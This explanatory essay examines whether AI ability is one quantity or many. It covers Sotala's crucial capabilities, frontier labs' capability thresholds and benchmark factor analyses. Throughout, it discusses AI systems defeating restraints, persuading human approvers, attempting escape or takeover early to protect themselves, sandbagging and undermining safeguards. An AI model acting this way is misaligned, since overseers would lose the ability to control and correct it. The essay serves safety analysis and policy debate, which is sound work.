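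Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter started from almost the same idea and reached a single number by giving simpler environments more weight, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that nobody can list and weight all possible goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. People would fail in nearly all environments, including the deep sea and the centre of a star. Humans naturally judge a language model by how well it performs in human surroundings, but a dolphin would be equally justified in judging people by their echolocation.

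They call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange*. A mind is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar means. They expect AI to have superhuman strengths alongside subhuman weaknesses, and never to pass through a stage at which it is humanlike overall. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect to see an AI that acts just like them before they see a superintelligent one may be caught off guard.

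There are two good replies to this account. First, many composites have weights that are arbitrary in general but reasonable for a particular purpose. Statisticians weight bread and rent in a price index by what households spend on them, and someone hiring a programmer can likewise weight an AI's skills by what the job needs. Second, the weights matter less the more strongly skills are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this when they say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information if the correlations are weak. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* found that a single score predicts AI models' benchmark results well, though it also found specialised models. However, a scale that works for comparing AI models may not work for comparing an AI with a person, because the two may have quite different patterns of skill.

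### One profile, several scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how close AI is to a well-educated adult, using one possible formula for combining abilities into a single score. It gives 10% of the total to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

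Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a plain average lets great strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He scored the same ability profiles with formulas that penalize unevenness to different degrees.

| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27% | 58% |
| Fourati's measure, averaged over lenient and strict formulas | 7% | 24% |
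| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |

(Fourati's plain average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the original.) The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would make the result zero. GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny constant. Depending on the formula, GPT-5 was more than halfway to the level of a well-educated adult, about a quarter of the way there, or at zero.

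GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it scored at least as high on all ten abilities, so no reasonable formula can put GPT-4 ahead. It was therefore safe to claim that GPT-5 was better, but not to claim how much better.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one choice among many. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *From Checklists to Clusters (2025)* calls equal weights arbitrary and proposes giving more weight to the abilities most central in studies of human test scores. This gives a reason for choosing particular weights, but it assumes that abilities central in people are also central in AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of strange intelligence gives grounds to doubt that assumption.

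### What a foolish mistake shows

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a practical lesson about adversarial testing, in which researchers look for inputs that make a system fail. The standard example is an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. Researchers can make it mislabel a photograph with changes too slight for people to notice. Critics have taken such failures as proof that these programs don't understand the categories they use.

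That conclusion depends on the linear model, in which intelligence is one quantity and a single mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, shows that a system is far below human level. If intelligence has many dimensions, the mistake shows only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that image classifiers respond consistently to features that people can't see. The classifiers were using real information in the images, though not the information that people use.

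By the same reasoning, a high IQ score may go with wider abilities in people, but it does not show that an AI has them. Mitchell makes a similar point in The Yale Review. Tests for humans, for instance, are designed for people who have not memorised thousands of books and much of the internet. An AI may also have been trained on the questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Or an AI may be right for the wrong reason. One network judged photographs of skin lesions partly by whether they contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed rulers beside malignant ones.

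Mitchell disagrees with the two philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel, about what the errors mean. They hold that a strange mistake on its own is no evidence against outstanding general intelligence. Mitchell thinks that jaggedness reveals limits that come from how language models learn. They train by predicting the next word in a text, whereas people seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, the errors are a sign of a general weakness in dealing with the unfamiliar, which would matter whenever an AI had to get past a restraint in a new situation.

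Performance on unfamiliar problems can distinguish the two accounts. If AI is merely strange, it should do better than people on some of these problems and worse on others. If it generalizes poorly, it should do worse on most problems far from its training data. Mitchell's example of a failure on altered problems does not settle the question for current models, because it comes from older ones, which got simple arithmetic questions wrong when researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail.

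Whichever account is right, an overseer who wants to know whether an AI is good at finding flaws in software has to test it on software.

### Which skills belong on the list

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every skill on a list, and a long enough list will rule out dominance between any two minds. If the list includes remembering thousands of acorns, people do not dominate squirrels. Yet squirrels' survival depends on what people do with the woods, and their better memory for acorns does not help them.

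*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, conceded that chimpanzees may beat humans at some specific mental tasks but argued that this stopped mattering at some point. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who had helped work out the argument, disagreed in part. He expected even very capable AI systems to do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves, especially when they attempt something really big. He added that they would learn to avoid situations that expose their weaknesses, as people learn to turn on the light in a dark room. He thought an AI catastrophe would therefore look weirder than most depictions of one, but that the risk would remain.

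A chimpanzee's advantages over humans stopped mattering because they didn't help in the contests that decided its fate. A restraint on an AI similarly limits which skills matter. An AI that has to persuade a human approver needs to understand people and argue well, and its weakness at folding laundry is irrelevant. The relevant skills are those the AI needs to get past the restraint and those its overseers need to block it. An AI that is better than its overseers at all of these skills is ahead of them for this purpose, however the skills are weighted.

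Kelly's objection therefore rules out a single intelligence score for an AI that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The claim "Restraints will hold until the AI is smarter than we are" has no definite meaning for such a system, because whether it is smarter depends on how much weight each ability gets. "AI isn't smarter than we are yet" has the same problem and so gives no reassurance, although Kelly himself concluded from the absence of a scale that a superhuman AI was a remote threat.

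The objection that intelligence has no single scale does not apply to superiority on every relevant skill, which needs no common scale. It is also compatible with Kaj Sotala's crucial capabilities, which do not depend on an overall ranking.

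## The case for a separate danger level in each skill

Even without comparing AI with people overall, we can ask whether a particular AI is good enough at one thing to do great harm. Kaj Sotala built an account of AI risk around that question. Three leading developers now take a similar approach in their safety policies, setting danger levels for individual skills such as hacking.

### Sotala's crucial capabilities

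Sotala made his argument in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, and summarised it in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He thought most writing on the subject followed one story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who concentrate on that story may overlook others, and critics can fairly object that it depends on many details all coming true.

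He therefore looked for *disjunctive* risks, which take the form "A or B or C could happen, and any one of them would be bad". A story with five steps, each 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a 17% chance of coming true, whereas five independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one occurs.

Superintelligence worries people because they assume it would have the skills needed to take over the world. Sotala asked about an AI that had only those skills. It might be worse than people at most things, and nobody would call it superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. He called it a "dumb" AI and warned that people who watch only for superintelligence could miss it. The crucial capabilities he examined were social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expected there were others, including some nobody has thought of. He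 also used this argument to answer the objection that intelligence has many dimensions, since an AI needs to be strong only in the dimensions that matter for taking over the world.

If $a_i$ is the AI's ability at skill $i$ and $c_i$ is the danger level for that skill, the AI is dangerous when

$$a_i \ge c_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

Unlike the usual definition of superintelligence, this condition requires only one skill to reach its danger level $c_i$. That level isn't defined by comparison with humans, so it may be above or below what the best human can do. Sotala pointed out that ordinary human intelligence is sometimes enough to be dangerous. For example, a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal.

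The danger level for a skill depends on how much harm counts as dangerous and on the state of the world's defences. For example, the level of skill in biological warfare that would pose a major risk depends on how well countries can detect and treat disease. Better vaccines would raise that level without any change to the AI, and neglect of public health would lower it. Restraints on the AI are also defences, so the same AI could be safe in one laboratory and dangerous in another with weaker restraints.

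### Smaller catastrophes and earlier attempts

Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala thought this set the bar too high, because an AI that destroyed most of humanity and was itself destroyed in the process would not meet it. He proposed a *major strategic advantage*, "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", and counted ten million or more deaths as a catastrophe. Lowering the bar for harm generally lowers the level at which each skill becomes dangerous.

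A hostile AI might act before it was almost sure to win, though people often assume it would cooperate until then. Sotala imagined two AI systems that could each win if they prepared for long enough. Each risks the other moving first, so each may do best to act while its chances are still slim. An AI might also want only enough freedom to protect itself from rivals, which takes less skill than world domination. On this account, the first attempts to get past restraints could come from systems that expect to fail, and some of those systems could do great damage before anyone contained them.

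Sotala also doubted that an AI would have to defeat its restraints, because its creators might lift them. They might do so for profit, under pressure from competitors, because they believe confinement is wrong, because they are confident the AI is safe, or out of desperation. Criminals might also do it. He described a company whose AI officially only gives advice. The advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by going against it, and human approval becomes a formality.

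### Human level as a proxy

On this view, "better than humans at all relevant tasks" is only a stand-in for the thresholds that matter, such as being able to speed up AI research, threaten a takeover or transform the economy. An AI could cross one of these while still worse than people at many things.

A single superhuman threshold becomes a worse substitute for separate danger levels as AI gets closer to reaching them. A forecaster in 1990 lost little by treating them all as one distant date, but a gap of two or three years between them matters to a developer deciding what to do this year. Such gaps are likely because skills improve at different rates. When an AI first reaches human level on the last skill that a dangerous task requires, it will probably be far above human level on others, and still below it on many skills that the task does not require.

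AI research is a good example. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people still do the other 10%, the project runs at most ten times faster, because the human part takes as long as before. Such an AI is far from replacing the researchers, but the speedup may be enough to produce a system that does replace them soon afterwards.

It is hard to judge which missing abilities are reassuring, because an AI need not do a task the way people do. Early chess programs that beat grandmasters were probably worse than their opponents at judging a position, but made up for it by searching through far more moves. Go programs that beat the best professionals later lost to a much weaker player who had learned of a glaring blind spot. Anyone listing the abilities needed to beat a Go champion would probably have included not having that blind spot.

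People still say "human-level" partly because they need some shorthand and this one is familiar. In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* (2023), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, observed that the word "intelligence" confuses public discussions. People define it differently, connect it with consciousness, or dismiss the risk because nobody can define it. She suggested replacing "superintelligence" with "superhuman capabilities", since the worry is about what a system can do, whether or not it understands anything.

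Krakovna expected planning, persuasion, deception and scientific skill to rise together as models grow, so she could accept much of the case for treating the gap as one quantity. Readers who replied to her saw a drawback in the new vocabulary. If deception is just one capability among many, people will ask why developers don't leave it out. One of them preferred to keep the term "cognitive ability" as well, because it helps explain why these skills tend to arrive together, whereas "capability" also covers the strength of a robot's arm.

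### Three companies' levels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that names certain dangers, describes a level of ability for each, and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of its three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could open up new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading from 2025, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at Critical.

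The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research and development. An AI reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use an existing type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few hundred experts whose scarcity now keeps a well-funded team from developing a new type. So a single domain has two danger levels, each for a different kind of user.

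Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, defines a Critical Capability Level as a point at which a model could pose a severe risk without precautions. The framework covers misuse in three areas, and treats machine-learning research and misalignment together. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a level needs a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body must approve it before general release.

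| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| What a level describes | How far the model could add to severe harm | Whom the AI could help, how far people rely on it, or how fast AI is progressing | What the model could do without precautions |
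| What reaching it triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A company plan for each threshold, and stricter advice for the whole industry | Precautions, a safety case and approval before general release |

Some of the consequences are more binding than others. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every developer should do, and says it cannot commit to the second on its own. But it promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over its competitors and no strong argument that the risk is contained.

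The levels are also described in words, so people have to judge whether a model fits them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed the April changes but criticised Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

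### Is persuasion on the list?

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion and set the Critical level at a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped the category. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as a retreat from treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the company's new criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of influence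 operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society as a whole has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a level for harmful manipulation. It applies to models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory". To test for harmful manipulation, researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI told to manipulate, an AI not told to, or material without AI. Afterwards, they measure people's attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

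Both companies could be right about their own question. Influence campaigns are usually slow and people can respond to them, which is a reason to leave them off a list of sudden disasters. But neither company wrote its persuasion level mainly with restraints in mind. An AI that wants a risky action approved only has to persuade one or two people once, and it might manage this long before it could shift a nation's opinions.

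### A critical level without a general verdict

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that it had. A model is at this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

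Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of this skill, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts examine Astra's work against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra had found unknown flaws in them and turned those flaws into working attacks. OpenAI judged from all of this evidence that Astra met the level.

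The level led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release, tighten the isolation of its training systems, and add monitoring that can stop a task. It had to guard against both criminals who might use Astra and harmful actions by Astra that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the broadly available version would have tighter limits than the one for selected testers. The new checks sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work.

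OpenAI did all of this without having to decide whether Astra was smarter than people. The level's wording also illustrates Sotala's point about defences. It refers to "hardened" targets, so if defenders use models like Astra to repair their software, a later model will need more skill to reach the level.

OpenAI used the Critical label to decide when restraints had to become stronger, not to predict when they would stop working, so the label did not mean that restraints had failed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework as Astra approached the Critical level, and that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

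### A level for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research fits Sotala's scheme less well. A model meets it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if AI progress doubles in speed, for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined yearly gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

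On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the safety document for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier. In that document, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the determination in the filing on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and the policy allows it to count expected as well as observed acceleration.

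Forecasts let a company act before the evidence is complete, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Even past acceleration was difficult to measure. Anthropic's August risk report estimated that progress had been less than double the normal pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated from the report's figures that the pace was 1.97 times normal. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this view.

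Anthropic says it watches AI research because this skill could make all the other threats on the list "develop very quickly". This is the conversion argument from the one-quantity view, used within a policy of separate levels. Once AI research nears its danger level, the levels for other skills may give much less warning than they seem to. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relayed a report that Anthropic was considering changing the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

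### Skills that nobody listed

A list protects people only against the dangers that the company writing it thought of. OpenAI tracks cyber skill and made its first Critical determination in that area, while Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for it. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, which OpenAI no longer does. These companies build similar systems but list different dangers, so at least some of them have left out something that a competitor considers severe. They may have reasons for doing so, and Anthropic says it also deals with risks outside the policy that contains its table.

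OpenAI's criteria require a danger to be measurable before the company will track it, so a skill that nobody knows how to test stays off the list however serious it is. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for some of these cases, including the ability to undermine safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Both affect whether restraints hold. Sotala's trusted adviser is even harder to catch, because its crucial skill is giving good business advice, and nobody would think to set a danger level for that.

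The one-quantity view has an advantage if skills are strongly correlated, as its proponents claim, because developers could then treat a high general score as a warning about skills that nobody has tested. If skills are only loosely related, developers have no such warning and must keep adding skills to the list.

### Skills that add up

Separate levels can also miss a danger that comes from several moderate skills together. Suppose an AI could defeat a certain restraint if it scored 80 in either hacking or persuasion, or 60 in both. An AI that scores 65 in each is below both separate levels but can still defeat the restraint. People can also supply skills that an AI lacks. A good strategist could decide when the AI should act and how to hide what it does, so the AI's own poor planning would give little protection.

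Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly meets this objection. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. No single condition has to be extraordinary, and the first two concern the role and access people have given the AI rather than its skills. This makes the test vaguer, since somebody has to decide what combination of access and subterfuge is too much.

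## Do AI abilities rise together?

Developers can treat a high general score as a warning about skills left off their lists only if AI models that are strong at one thing are usually strong at others. The idea that AI ability is a single quantity depends on the same pattern.

Researchers test whether AI abilities rise together by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They find this pattern almost everywhere, but they disagree about its cause. The cause determines whether the pattern extends to skills that nobody has tested.

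### Correlation between benchmarks

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, a model's score on one test is no guide to its score on the other. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off near the maximum, so researchers often compare the order in which models finish instead of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

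$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. Suppose four models finish first to fourth on a maths test, and the top two swap places on a coding test. Those two models have each moved one place, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

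Some of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at nearly anything. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. It also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks, so any single correlation is rough.

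A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but both improve every year. A model's score on each skill is a trend, which is the same for all models of its date, plus the model's own strength or weakness at that skill. If the trend contributes variance $T$ to each score and the individual strengths contribute variance $U$, the correlation between the two skills is

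$$r = \frac{T}{T+U}$$

If the trend contributes three times as much variance as the individual strengths, the correlation is 0.75, about what Epoch AI found. Among models released in the same month, the trend contributes no variance, so the correlation is zero.

Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. If four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on hacking and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on planning, the scores correlate perfectly, but all four models are bad at planning.

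### Looking for a main component

With 17 benchmarks there are 136 pairs, so researchers need a way to summarise them, such as principal component analysis. They rescale the benchmarks to have the same average and spread, then find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most, which is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

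If $p$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same value $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)\,r}{p}$$

The first principal component of ten benchmarks would explain 10% of the variance if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and 73% if every pair correlated at 0.7. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the correlations are high, and doesn't add independent evidence.

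In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied the method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. The first component, which he called general capability, captured about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest maths problems to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, so the component is close to a plain average of the benchmark scores.

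Researchers can check whether a further component is real with a parallel analysis, which compares each component with what the same method finds in a table of random numbers of the same size. Burnham's second component was borderline on this test, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave high weight to tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of video, visual physics and very hard maths. A colleague told him that the pattern was Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

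He thought that Claudiness reflected Anthropic's deliberate focus on coding and computer work. The effect is small. Most models lacked scores on some tests, so he filled each gap using the five most similar cases in the data, which might have made the data look more orderly than they are.

### How one index combines many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index has to compare models that never took the same tests. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and assumed that

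$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

The published fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. If the difficulty is 3 instead, the predicted scores are 6% and 33%.

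A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to the actual scores. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers fixed one benchmark's difficulty at zero to anchor the scale.

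The formula predicts that a model with higher capability than another will score higher on every benchmark with a positive slope. The researchers chose this simplification while acknowledging that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities. The size of the formula's prediction errors is evidence of how reasonable the simplification is.

The formula's predictions were usually close. It explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The exceptions followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The average hides such strengths, and a single one could be enough for an AI to defeat a restraint that depends on the AI lacking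 it.

### Factor analysis

This way of summarising abilities comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a *general factor*, one underlying variable that accounts for most of the shared variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Researchers usually find a larger share for AI models.

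Factor analysis differs from principal component analysis because it assumes that each test also measures something of its own, including errors such as confusing instructions. With one general factor $g$, a model's rescaled score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + \varepsilon_j$$

The *loading* $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part specific to that test. The factor accounts for $\lambda_j^2$ of the test's variance. If the test-specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$.

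A single factor may not explain the correlations between tests. Suppose that maths, coding and history tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor. If that factor were enough, the correlation would be 0.72 between maths and coding, 0.63 between maths and history, and 0.56 between coding and history. If maths and coding actually correlate at 0.9, the researcher adds a second factor that those two tests share. With several factors, the researcher can divide the *common variance* (the part of the scores that the tests share) among them and see how much the largest one accounts for.

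Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors underlie their abilities. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, while a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

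### Zhu's test on current models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines how many factors underlie AI models' benchmark scores and whether extra factors help to predict anything. It uses a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through the same tests. The data, captured on 6 July 2026, cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step use of tools, and the other eight cover scientific knowledge, coding, physics, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had taken all twelve tests.

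Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula above gives for twelve tests correlating at 0.79. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but Zhu also fitted three to measure how far the first outweighed the others. The first explained 74.5% of the common variance.

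Release date explained about half the variation in the first factor. Zhu therefore fitted a trend line against release date for each benchmark and repeated the analysis using only each model's distance above or below the line. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 points would confirm the hypothesis about dates, and so reported the result as a failure. The 0.1-point shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the first factor's share before the date adjustment rose to 90.2% and the drop grew to 24.1 points.

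Parallel analysis still supported a single factor after the adjustment, so among models of about the same age, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at others.

In a second test, Zhu hid the scores on each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted them from the remaining eleven benchmarks. The table shows how well the hidden scores could be predicted from different kinds of information, using the best prediction method for each.

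| Information used | Variation explained in the hidden scores | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% | 0.74 |
| First factor alone | 11% | 0.95 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |

Three factors did slightly better than the plain average. The 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero, and the improvement held for three of the four benchmarks individually and with two, four or five factors. The first factor did very badly alone, even though it accounts for most of the common variance, which is a reason not to treat a "first factor" as a ready-made measure of general ability.

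The advantage of several factors appeared only with linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. This advantage reversed with tree methods, which sort the models into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree methods were less accurate overall, so the linear result probably deserves more weight.

Zhu found only one factor worth keeping but predicted better with three. A factor was kept only if it stood out from random noise, and Zhu's second component explained 0.91 times the variance of a single test, below the cut-off of 1.57 set using random data. A pattern too weak to meet that cut-off can still improve predictions a little, so current models could have real specialisations that don't show up as separate factors.

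For restraints, the 77% is encouraging because it suggests that a general score gives a fair idea of how a model will do on a test it has not taken. But whenever Zhu hid one work benchmark, the other three remained in the data, and Zhu did not try the harder case of hiding all four at once. Someone who wants to infer persuasive skill from tests that don't cover persuasion faces that harder case and should expect larger errors.

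### Is the general factor just size?

Bigger language models usually do better on most tests, so model size could produce a general factor much as release date can. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted a curve that predicts each task's score from the model's size. When he subtracted the predictions, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

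An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one factor that explained 72% of the common variance and correlated with model size. Kearns concluded that this factor was mainly a stand-in for size. When he built a statistical model in which size influences the factors directly, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

However, Kearns also replaced the assumption of straight-line relationships with an S-shaped curve like the one in the Epoch index. With the S-shaped curve but no information about size, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The change of curve therefore accounts for most of the break-up, so his results are weaker evidence than he suggests for the general factor being an illusion created by size.

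The data are also weaker than the number of models suggests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied the same leaderboard and noted that many entries are modified versions of a few base models. They compared six possible structures for the scores and continued with one that has a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error on held-out answers was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone. This small difference fits Zhu's result that one dimension explains most of the scores and others explain a little more.

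It is also debatable whether to subtract size at all. If size improves every ability, it is the shared cause that the one-quantity view proposes, and subtracting it removes the evidence for that view. The same problem applies to release date. Newer models have better data and algorithms, and Zhu notes that adjusting for date removes this real progress along with any other effect of the calendar. The lower correlations after adjustment are useful to a buyer comparing two models of the same size or age, but not to a forecaster trying to predict whether the next, larger model will improve at everything.

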